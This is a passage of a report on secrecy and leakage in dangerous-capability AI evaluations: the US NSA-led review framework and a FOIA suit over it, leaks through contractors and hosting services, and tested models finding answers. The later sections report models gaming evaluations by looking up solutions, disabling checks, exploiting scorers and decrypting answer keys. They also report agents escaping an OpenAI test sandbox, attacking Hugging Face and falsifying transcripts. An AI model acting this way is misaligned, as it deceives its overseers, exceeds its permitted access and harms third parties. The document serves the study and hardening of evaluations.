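- A covered model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security, but the framework clearly defines neither standard.
- During a 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access to it.
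- The developer's own employees have restricted access to the model during that time.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single office.

None of this is official. Axios and POLITICO agree about open models, which makes that claim more credible, though the same few people may have talked to both. The restriction on employees is harder to judge. A developer would lose up to a month of work on its newest model, which is a lot to ask when participation is voluntary, but the order does allow for precautions against "insider risk".

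The exemption for open models is the most useful detail for anyone who wants to avoid the test. If the reports are right, a developer can stay outside the framework by publishing its model's weights. Giving away what it normally sells would be an expensive way to avoid a 30-day review. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. The exemption will matter more if open models catch up.

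Whoever the sources were, POLITICO published its story less than a day after the meeting. An evaluator that briefs competing companies together should assume that the contents will soon be public, and should leave out anything that would be harmful to publish. The White House may well have done this, since neither outlet reported anything about the test questions or the level of the threshold.

Officials themselves added little. On 27 August, according to DiMolfetta, the deputy director of the NSA said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. His remark is consistent with the reported exemption, because the NSA can download an open model without the developer's help.

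The benchmark may not have been ready by then. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote in September that the benchmark appeared to have missed its 1 August deadline, although the White House later insisted that the framework was on time. The agencies could have finished a framework that refers to a threshold before the NSA had settled the threshold itself.

### The request for records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any parts it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

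It wanted the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It asked for the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate repairs to software flaws.

Protect Democracy told the court that it was not seeking classified information and that the classified benchmarks and thresholds were "not the subject of these requests". Even if it won everything it asked for, the released records would therefore show how the government runs its reviews but not what score a model needs to trigger one.

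The group asked the agencies to hurry, partly because new models were passing through the review every few weeks. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group sued in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month (proposed order, Protect Democracy, 2026).

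The first release came within two weeks. Its 132 pages were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in it except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Marcus is a prominent critic of the AI industry and was critical of the policy, but he linked to the file so that readers could check his account.

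On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. The main answer came on 30 October in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director on behalf of all four defendants, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on an AI news site. The defendants had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part.

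The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that this happened despite a September agreement between the administration and the plaintiff. The agreement may have covered only timing, since the plaintiff's lead counsel had told Marcus that she expected to settle a production schedule soon. An agency that promises to answer by a certain date can still claim exemptions when it answers.

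### What the index of withheld records gave away

With the letter came a *Vaughn* index, a list that takes its name from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a court ruling of 1973. A requester can't argue about a document that it has never seen, so the agency has to identify each record it is withholding and justify the exemption it claims. In its original requests, Protect Democracy (2026) also asked how much of each mixed document was exempt and how that material was spread through it. The entries, as Bot Mutiny describes them, were these:

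| Withheld records | Length and date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages, 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages, 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 pages, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

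These few lines are the best official evidence about the scheme since the order. They confirm that a finished framework exists and is dated one day before the deadline. Seven pages are too few to hold both a set of rules and a bank of test questions, so the benchmark is presumably a separate document.

The emails show that the government was already clearing partners for early access under the scheme. It said their names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office, so the partners are probably customers of the AI companies, and the companies probably propose them.

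The first of these records is dated 25 June, 23 days after the order and five weeks before the framework. The NSA may have had a working threshold by then, or officials may have been treating models as covered without one. Alternatively, the person who wrote the index in October may have applied the new term to older emails.

The government cited the draft order as the record that covers the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It contains discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The index lists no finished legal opinion. One may exist in an office that the group didn't ask, but the four defendants did not identify one.

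An evaluator subject to this kind of law should expect titles, dates and page counts to become public and choose its titles accordingly. US agencies can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists, but that was hardly possible here because an official had already announced the framework.

### The exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. According to the letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This seems to conflict with the official's remark on 3 August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified the framework later, which US rules allow under stricter conditions, or a few passages may refer to the classified threshold. If only a few passages were classified, the agency could normally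 black them out and release the rest.

Exemption 3 protects information that another law requires or allows an agency to withhold. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects what companies tell the government about cyber threats in order to encourage them to share it. It isn't obvious that the Act covers a framework the government wrote itself.

Courts have sometimes treated Exemptions 1 and 3 almost as one. The Justice Department's *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which both claims depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. But that case involved a law about intelligence sources, and the 2015 Act raises a separate question.

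Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. It fits the emails well if the names in them really come from customer lists, because knowing who a company's customers are is valuable to its rivals.

Exemption 5 protects internal government papers that would be privileged in a lawsuit, and the letter mentions legal advice, internal deliberation and presidential communications. Legal advice about a draft order is a typical example of what the exemption protects. The case for applying the deliberation privilege to the framework is weaker, because that privilege mainly covers advice given before a decision, and the framework is a finished document that officials have already shown to companies. The presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover final documents.

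The law formally favours disclosure. In another freedom-of-information case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained that a judge reviews the agency's refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and puts the burden of proof on the agency. In practice, though, judges give a lot of weight to official predictions about national security. An agency can also usually keep withholding a fact it has never officially confirmed, so press reports don't help the plaintiff much. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the withheld records by 6 November.

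### What outsiders know about each layer

The table describes the situation in early November 2026. "Confirmed" means the fact comes from the order or from the government's answers in the lawsuit.

| Layer | What outsiders know | How they know it | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope rule | A model is covered if it crosses a threshold for cyber capability | Confirmed: the order | How the framework words the rule |
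| | Open models are exempt | Anonymous: Axios and POLITICO | Where the line between open and closed falls |
| Subject matter | Advanced cyber capabilities | Confirmed: the order | Which skills and which kinds of target |
| Items, answer key and scoring rule | Only that the benchmark is classified | Confirmed: the order | All of the content |
| Threshold | The NSA director determines it | Confirmed: the order | Its level, and whether it is final |
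| Results | Officials have treated at least one model as covered | Confirmed: the index, as Bot Mutiny describes it | Which models, and how they scored |
| Names of participants | Kratsios and Klein took part in discussions | Confirmed: the redacted pages, as Marcus describes them | The full list of developers and all the trusted partners |
| Review procedure | The government can have access for up to 30 days | Confirmed: the order | The terms that developers accept |
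| | Secure environment, logged access, limits on the developer's staff | Anonymous: Axios | Whether any of this is accurate |

The layers that would help someone cheat on the test or copy an attack have not come out by any of these routes. The disclosures have mostly described procedures, and most of the argument since August has been about whether the government should have published those procedures itself.

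### The case against secrecy

The broadest objection is that secret rules give the executive branch power that nobody can check. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review a decision they can't identify. No statute expressly authorises the review, yet officials are influencing which customers may use a powerful technology and when. If they left a company off the list because of its politics, outsiders couldn't distinguish that from a security decision.

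The group thinks this danger is real. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's page on the case, accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against AI developers that restricted how their technology could be used.

A developer also has no clear way to contest a decision. Suppose the benchmark's scoring program wrongly counts some failed break-ins as successes, which pushes a harmless model over the threshold. The developer can't find the fault because it can't see the program. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the developer will see its result only if officials choose to show it. Even then, it has nobody to appeal to under the order. A company that the government rejects as a trusted partner is worse off, because it may never learn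 that it was considered.

Companies that were briefed also have an advantage. They know what the government expects and can plan a release around it, while a start-up has to rely on newspapers. This affects their customers and investors too. Protect Democracy points out that a business may not know whether its software supplier has early access to a covered model, and that independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way to apply. This is both unfair and a security problem, because early access is meant to help defenders find flaws before attackers have the same model, and much important software depends on volunteers.

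The objection most relevant to test design is that outsiders can't tell whether the review looks for the right dangers. In July 2026, AI models escaped their environment during an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published long accounts of what had gone wrong. Protect Democracy argues that the people now trying to prevent a repeat can't know whether the government's review tests for this failure, or whether their own safeguards conflict with its requirements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order and similarly calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

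### The case for it

The government has a strong reason to hide the benchmark. A good test of hacking ability has to include realistic targets and working methods of attack, which would show a hostile state what the United States can detect, as Hickok noted. Even the threshold may be hard to publish safely, because a score means little without some description of the tasks behind it, and that description could be sensitive too. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's view that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret.

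It is also reasonable to keep trusted partners' names secret. AI companies handed over their customer lists in confidence, and they may stop cooperating with a voluntary scheme if the government publishes those lists. The order commits the government to confidentiality for developers and protection of their intellectual property. Thieves could also use a list of partners to find organisations that hold a powerful hacking tool that isn't yet on sale, and some of those organisations will be easier to break into than an AI company.

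The administration can also argue that it isn't regulating anyone, because developers choose whether to take part and the order expressly disclaims compulsory licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the purpose as stronger cyber defence and continued American leadership in AI. On this view the framework is closer to a set of confidential contracts than to a law, and the public has no more right to read it than to read other such contracts. Officials also need to discuss a draft order frankly with their lawyers.

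These reasons are much stronger for withholding the benchmark, the partners and the legal advice than for withholding the framework. The plaintiff has already given up its claim to the benchmark and the threshold. If the seven pages mainly explain how to apply, how long a review lasts and who decides, publishing them with the sensitive lines blacked out would help new companies and outside experts at little risk to security. If they describe what the NSA is looking for, the government's refusal is more reasonable. Only someone who has read the pages can tell which they do, and a judge can ask to read them in private.

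Another part of the same government has been more open about a hazardous subject. CAISI developed a chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, which withheld the test data but disclosed the subject areas and described a typical question, according to FedScoop. Scale also reported that models were generally about 50% accurate, with the best near 67%, and that they often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The NSA may not be able to disclose as much about a classified cyber test, but it could probably name some of the broad skills it measures without helping an attacker.

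How much the hidden rules matter depends largely on how voluntary the framework is. If developers can decline without consequences, the rules are mainly an inconvenience, because anyone who dislikes them can stay out. But the order leaves other government powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them in its June directive to Anthropic. Developers who remember that directive may not feel free to refuse.

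According to Faegre Drinker, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would remove the ambiguity by making NSA review compulsory, with penalties. That would address the complaint that Congress never authorised the review. It would also make an appeals process much more important, because a developer that thought the secret test's result was wrong could no longer withdraw from the review.

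## Disclosure through the people and companies that handle the test

The US government has classified its test questions, but few evaluators can do the same. Most rely on freelance experts, contractors and commercial computing services, which all need copies of some of the material to do their work.

### The path of one question

Question 17 in the hotel-safe test is about why a worn spring lets the lock slip. A locksmith writes the question and a reference answer at home and emails both to the contractor that recruited her. A second locksmith checks the answer. The contractor adds the question to a spreadsheet with the other 99 and sends the file to the evaluator, whose staff load it into a testing program. The program sends question 17 to a reseller, a company that sells access to other companies' models, and the reseller passes it to the host. The chatbot's response comes back the same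 way.

The program then has to mark the response. For open-ended questions, it may send the question, the response and the reference answer to a second AI model for marking. If another company hosts that model, that company receives the answer key, which the tested chatbot's host never saw.

| Who handles the question | What they can copy | How it might get out |
|---|---|---|
| Question writers and reviewers | The questions they worked on, with answers | They discuss one with a colleague, or ask a chatbot to improve the wording |
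| Contractor | The whole set, with the answer key | Somebody leaves a shared folder open |
| Evaluator's staff | Everything, including the threshold and results | An employee leaves with a copy, or a thief gets a password |
| Reseller | Questions and responses | It logs the traffic that it passes on |
| Host of the tested model | Questions and responses | It stores them, or an intruder copies them |
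| Host of the marking model | Questions, responses and the answer key | The same ways |

The developer may appear anywhere in the lower half of this table, because it often hosts its own model. If it also runs the test, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it holds the answer key too.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts about the security risks of outside evaluation. The paper is mainly about protecting developers' closed models, but several of the risks it identifies apply equally to an evaluator's questions: accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work has ended. Google supported the project, which did not cover testing by government regulators.

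Attackers stole a key that the evaluator METR used to reach AI models and spent METR's credits, according to GajShield, a security company. They reportedly got the key out of an AI agent. GajShield's account concerns credits, not test questions, but an evaluator's stolen credentials can give access to more than its credits, especially if the same password protects stored results.

### What a host sees, and what it promises

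A host's computers have to read a question before the model can answer it. Encryption protects the text on its way there, but each company that routes or processes the request decrypts it. Sending a question to a hosted model therefore discloses it to the host, whatever the contract says about what happens next. Kaspersky warns that a reseller can also see all the traffic between a customer and the model, because it passes through the reseller's server.

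An evaluator can avoid showing the test to a model's developer by running an open-weight model on its own machines. With a closed model it usually can't, unless the developer agrees to use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs an agreed program on data the processor's operator cannot read.

Many AI companies keep requests after answering them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* lists training, safety and monitoring for abuse among their reasons, and says that some keep the data indefinitely. Abuse monitoring is a problem for dangerous-capability tests because it is meant to flag questions such as how to make a pathogen. An employee of the company may then read the test question, unless the evaluator has arranged an exception.

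Some hosts offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store requests or responses. If the host keeps the promise, it has no stored questions that it could later train on or that an intruder could later steal. The promise doesn't prevent anyone from reading a question while the host is processing it. It also doesn't bind other companies unless they have accepted the same terms, and the evaluator usually can't check whether any company has deleted the data.

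### Two million invented secrets

In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the cybersecurity company Dragos, reports an experiment on what happens to requests after they leave the customer. His evidence comes from ordinary commercial AI services rather than capability tests, but the questions in a capability test may travel through the same kinds of service.

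*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment that ran from July to November 2026. A researcher's team sent nearly two million prompts containing invented secrets, such as unique web links, passwords and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. The team sent each secret only once, to one provider, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. When somebody opened a link or tried a key, the team could tell which prompt it had come from.

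The team found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosts. In the largest case, thieves took about 200 Amazon keys in a few short periods in late October. They tried some within hours, according to Cybernews, and then made tens of thousands of requests with them. None of the three hosts knew about the thefts until Moore told them.

Faisal also reports that the thieves took every request sent during those periods. An evaluator may send all its questions to a host in a single afternoon, and if that afternoon falls within a theft, the thieves get the whole set. Spreading the questions over several weeks would make the thieves less likely to get all of them but more likely to get some.

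Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that one link was opened from China 24 days after the team sent it, and that several other devices then opened it. Faisal adds that the link had appeared in a Chinese company's internal chat, so somebody had probably found it in a stored request and shared it with colleagues.

Privacy settings often made no difference. Faisal describes a Chinese AI lab that fetched the links from more than half of the requests sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Software can open links automatically, so the fetches don't prove that anyone at the lab read the requests.

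Three hosting companies have since published their own accounts of how customers' requests got out. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises these accounts, which show that a no-retention promise does not guarantee that requests stay private.

| Company | What it says happened | Would a kept promise of zero retention have helped? |
|---|---|---|
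| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a password, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of requests from June and July | Yes, because there would have been no samples to download |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November | Not against an attacker who copies requests as they arrive |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November | No, because the promise would have bound Novita and not MiniMax |

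The Novita case is the most worrying for test design because MiniMax is the developer. An evaluator could have chosen Novita to keep its questions away from MiniMax, and some of the questions would have reached MiniMax anyway.

It isn't certain that these are the three hosts Moore caught. ENTER.CO reports that OpenRouter, a large reseller, removed all three companies from its service after the experiment. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* also reports that OpenRouter removed three hosts, but says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. OpenRouter says nobody breached its own systems. It has withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 connections to models until they pass new checks.

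Techno-Science points out that the experiment doesn't show that all AI providers disclose what customers send them. Much of the trouble involved resellers and cheaper hosts. Moore recommends buying directly from a leading provider, as a careful evaluator probably would, but the results provide little evidence about how safe that is. The thieves also wanted usable keys, and may have had no interest in a question about laboratory methods.

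However, the team could detect a theft only when somebody used a secret. It would have missed a thief who copied the text and did nothing with it, so the three hosts are a minimum. The team also mapped about 2,000 routes, and hundreds included a system it could not identify, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. An evaluator that sends questions through a reseller may therefore be unable to list the companies that have seen them.

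### Who could see FrontierMath

The evaluator can also share the questions under a contract. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Its contract with OpenAI prevented it from revealing this until about 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then added an acknowledgement to its paper.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. This became a public controversy in January 2025, after someone complained about it in a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

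Later that month Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Because that set was unfinished, Epoch could not yet use it to check the 25% score that OpenAI had announced for o3 in December. Holding back only the solutions is also weaker protection than holding back the problems, because a developer with enough money can pay mathematicians to solve the problems.

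In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The score isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the public version was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computation, and Epoch was using a newer version of the benchmark.

Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and access, and it has withheld part of the benchmark from OpenAI. Both changes would have been easy to make at the start. The problem was the secrecy rather than the funding, since expert questions are expensive and someone has to pay for them.

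### The contractors' open folders

Contractors have exposed documents through carelessness. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which organises human workers to produce training data, had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The documents included instructions for improving Google's chatbot that were marked confidential, material from a project for xAI, and private details about Scale's workers. Scale said it would investigate, and it stopped its staff from sharing documents publicly.

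A month later the same outlet found a spreadsheet from another contractor, Surge AI, in an open Google Drive folder. It listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when helping to train Anthropic's Claude and more than 50 they had to avoid, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list.

The two cases exposed training guidance, project data and personnel records, but neither is known to have exposed the questions, answer key or threshold of a dangerous-capability test. They are still relevant because contractors that do this work may also write tests, as Scale does, including the chemistry benchmark it made with CAISI. An open link would expose a spreadsheet of test questions just as easily. Scale may well protect its test questions more carefully than these documents, but an evaluator that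 hires a contractor should ask where the files are and who can open them.

### Rules for limiting who has seen what

Evaluators have adopted several rules to deal with these problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes reasoning puzzles for AI models, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for the second version of its test. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet and accepts that their hosts will see the puzzles. It keeps the private set for a competition in which entrants' programs run on computers without internet access. The private set is much better protected, but the foundation can't use it on a model whose developer won't hand over the weights.

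Scale AI uses a different rule for its private leaderboards, which rank models on hidden questions. When it launched them in 2024, it said it would list a model only the first time its developer encountered the questions, because a developer that hosts its own model can record the questions during the test. The hotel-safe evaluator could apply this rule by giving the developer's first chatbot the original 100 questions and writing a parallel form for the next one. If the developer released four chatbots a year, the evaluator would need 400 questions for that developer alone. The forms would also have to be equally difficult for a threshold of 60 to mean the same thing each time.

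The first-encounter rule depends on knowing when the first encounter took place. If a host forwards questions to the developer by mistake, as Novita did with some customers' requests, the developer's next model could take the test with a record that wrongly shows no earlier exposure. The rule also doesn't reduce information hazard, because a single encounter is enough to disclose a dangerous method.

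Evaluators can have the people who handle a test sign non-disclosure agreements. When Epoch gathered about 30 mathematicians in Berkeley in May 2025 to write harder problems, they had to sign one that allowed them to discuss the problems only on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *Scientific American* reported that the organisers feared an AI model might scan ordinary email and learn from it. With such an agreement, honest people know exactly what to avoid, and the evaluator can sue a signatory who breaks it. It can't make a leaked question secret again, and it deters a careless or dishonest signatory only if the evaluator is likely to find out who was responsible. The agreement should also leave the evaluator free to say who paid for the test and who has seen it, which Epoch's first contract with OpenAI did not.

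Dividing the work among several people reduces what any one of them can give away. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving people access only to what they need, and only for as long as they need it. In the hotel-safe test, five locksmiths could write 20 questions each without seeing one another's work. The staff who send questions to the chatbot wouldn't need the reference answers. Other staff could mark the responses with an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers, so no outside host would receive the reference answers. But fewer people would see the whole test, so fewer could notice contradictory questions or a missing subject.

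### No known leak of a complete set

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public report that anyone handling a confidential dangerous-capability test has leaked its full set of questions. The closest cases involve an ordinary mathematics benchmark that its funder could see, contractors' training documents, and commercial requests containing made-up secrets.

An undetected leak would leave the same public record. Copying a file leaves the original in place, as Aitel pointed out with the example of stolen chairs, and a test question, unlike Moore's secrets, has no alarm attached. A contractor who passed on the spreadsheet would have good reason to say nothing. If the developer then trained on it, knowingly or not, the next model's score would rise, but people would expect a newer model to score higher anyway. An evaluator that did discover the leak might quietly replace the questions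 to avoid embarrassment or to keep attackers from looking for the file.

The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has leaked. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has leaked its questions, and that the public hears about one leak in four. Of every 100 such tests, 15 would have leaked without a report and 80 would not have leaked, so hearing nothing should lower the evaluator's estimate only to about 16% (15 out of 95).

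## When the tested model finds the answers

Even if everyone who handles a test is careful, the tested model may find the material on its own. Many capability tests now run the model as an agent, which works through a task in repeated steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Evaluators provide these tools because real users have them, but the model can also use them to open web pages and files that contain test material.

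Suppose the hotel-safe evaluator gives the chatbot a browser, since a real guest would have a phone. On the question about the worn spring, the chatbot might find a locksmiths' manual that explains the fault. That answer should earn the point, because the chatbot could find the same manual for a guest. But it might instead find the reference answers in a folder that the evaluator left on the computer where the chatbot runs its programs. A point earned that way isn't evidence of danger, because a guest wouldn't have that folder.

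A model can also come across part of the test material. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that show a test's name or a question's number, pages that give enough of a question's context to narrow the search, and pages that state the answer. When a page states the answer, the test measures only whether the model can copy it.

Writing new questions doesn't always help. CAISI points out that a model can find answers during a test even if the questions are too new for it to have trained on them.

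### Answers in CAISI's own test records

In late 2025 CAISI published the results of using an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. People confirmed each successful case. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, even if the model breaks no stated rule. The definition covers solution contamination and "grader gaming", in which a model scores well with the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

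| Benchmark | What the models used | Runs that succeeded this way (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions | Solutions that people had posted online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | Newer versions of the software, which already contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Checks in the code that the model switched off | 0.2% |
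| CVE-Bench: attacks on known software flaws | A scorer that looked for the effect of an attack and ignored its cause | 4.8% |

The averages hide differences between models. GPT-5 found three of the Cybench answers online and o3 found one, while CAISI caught no other model doing so. On SWE-bench Verified, only o4-mini passed tasks by tampering with checks or adding code to suit the tests, which it did in five of its 498 tasks (1%).

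Agents also found a Cybench solution without searching the internet. Someone had accidentally left it in a task setup file that the agents could open. CAISI gives no separate figure for how much this raised scores.

CAISI's version of CVE-Bench is not public and includes some private tasks. This secrecy did not protect against the most common form of cheating in the table, because the models exploited the scorer, which they could do without having seen the tasks before.

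Most of these percentages are too small to change an average score much, but they could matter if a single success triggers a safeguard. If an evaluator counts a model as dangerous once it solves any expert-level task, one copied solution is enough to give the wrong result.

CAISI's *Background* also cites a larger effect. Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. CAISI names neither the benchmark nor the sample behind this figure, so it may not apply to a whole test score. If it covers only questions whose answers the models had found on the site, and those were 3 in every 100, a fall of 15 percentage points on them would lower the overall score by less than half a point.

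Cutting off the internet would prevent such searches, but it would also change what the test measures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models internet access in a series of cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. An evaluator that makes the same choice has to check afterwards where the model's answers came from.

### Encrypted answers with a public key

BrowseComp is a public benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Its answers are online in encrypted form. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had recovered them during a test. According to The Decoder, the model identified the benchmark, found the decryption key in public code, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

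The effect on the published scores was small. Anthropic had tested the model both alone and as several agents sharing the work. In the multi-agent test, an improved detection system found 11 unintended solutions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. When Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly, which lowered the score by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The 11 cases include unintended solutions of any kind, so they don't show how often the model decrypted an answer.

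In the runs where the model worked alone, the system found three more cases. Anthropic marked them wrong without a second attempt, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The other re-run suggests this may be slightly too harsh, since a model that copies an answer can sometimes find it without copying.

Encrypting a public answer file reduces accidental contamination, because it keeps readable answers off web pages that a developer might collect as training data. But it can't stop someone who sets out to read the file if the key, the one thing Kerckhoffs wanted kept secret, is also public.

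A public benchmark can hardly avoid the risk that the tested model finds the answers, because everyone who runs it needs them to mark the responses. An evaluator with a confidential test can keep the decryption key, or better still the answers, on a separate computer the tested model cannot reach. The evaluator also has little reason to publish an encrypted copy, which anyone who downloaded it could keep for years and read if the key ever got out.

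### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test in which many agents already had the answers. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident.

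OpenAI had intended to keep the agents offline and separate, but they got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. METR therefore judged that they attacked another company's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

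OpenAI puts more emphasis than METR on the search for answers, and calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible if the search for answers started the activity and uncertainty about the scorer kept it going. METR's judgement rests partly on the reasoning the agents wrote in about 1,300 transcripts. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and it found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

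The incident also exposed test material. OpenAI reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. An evaluator's private test could leak this way even if the evaluator had nothing to do with the test the agents were taking.

A scoring rule can be more useful to a model than an answer key because the model may be able to exploit one weakness in the rule on every task, while each answer helps with only one task and may score nothing if the scorer also checks the method. The hotel-safe test gives one point for each fault correctly named. If it takes nothing off for wrong guesses, a chatbot could answer every question by listing every fault a lock can have, and score close to 100 without seeing the answer key.

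Impossible tasks make this worse, because the only way to pass them is to tamper with the scorer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and CAISI reports that some leading models cheated on them in most cases. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

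OpenAI might have removed the motive for the attack by telling the agents how the scorer worked, but METR thinks the agents could then have submitted the flags they already had and passed. Their wrong guess about the scorer helped protect the results but made their behaviour much more dangerous. A safer design would have scored the method as well as the flag and given the agents a way to report that a task was impossible.

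### How often models attempt to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. The models had to find a flag hidden in a simulated computer system. Each task had rules about which systems they could attack and what they could do, and nobody prompted them to break the rules. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it on examples of cheating that people had identified, but still treats the resulting rates as minimums.

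Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for the five models, with 475 runs for each:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

These rates are much higher than most of CAISI's because they include failed attempts to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the test software for the answer. AISI also reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand, and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected the results.

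More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat. AISI suggests that how a developer trains a model matters as well as how capable the model is. A more capable model that cheats at the same rate could still do more damage, because its attempts may be harder to notice and more likely to work.

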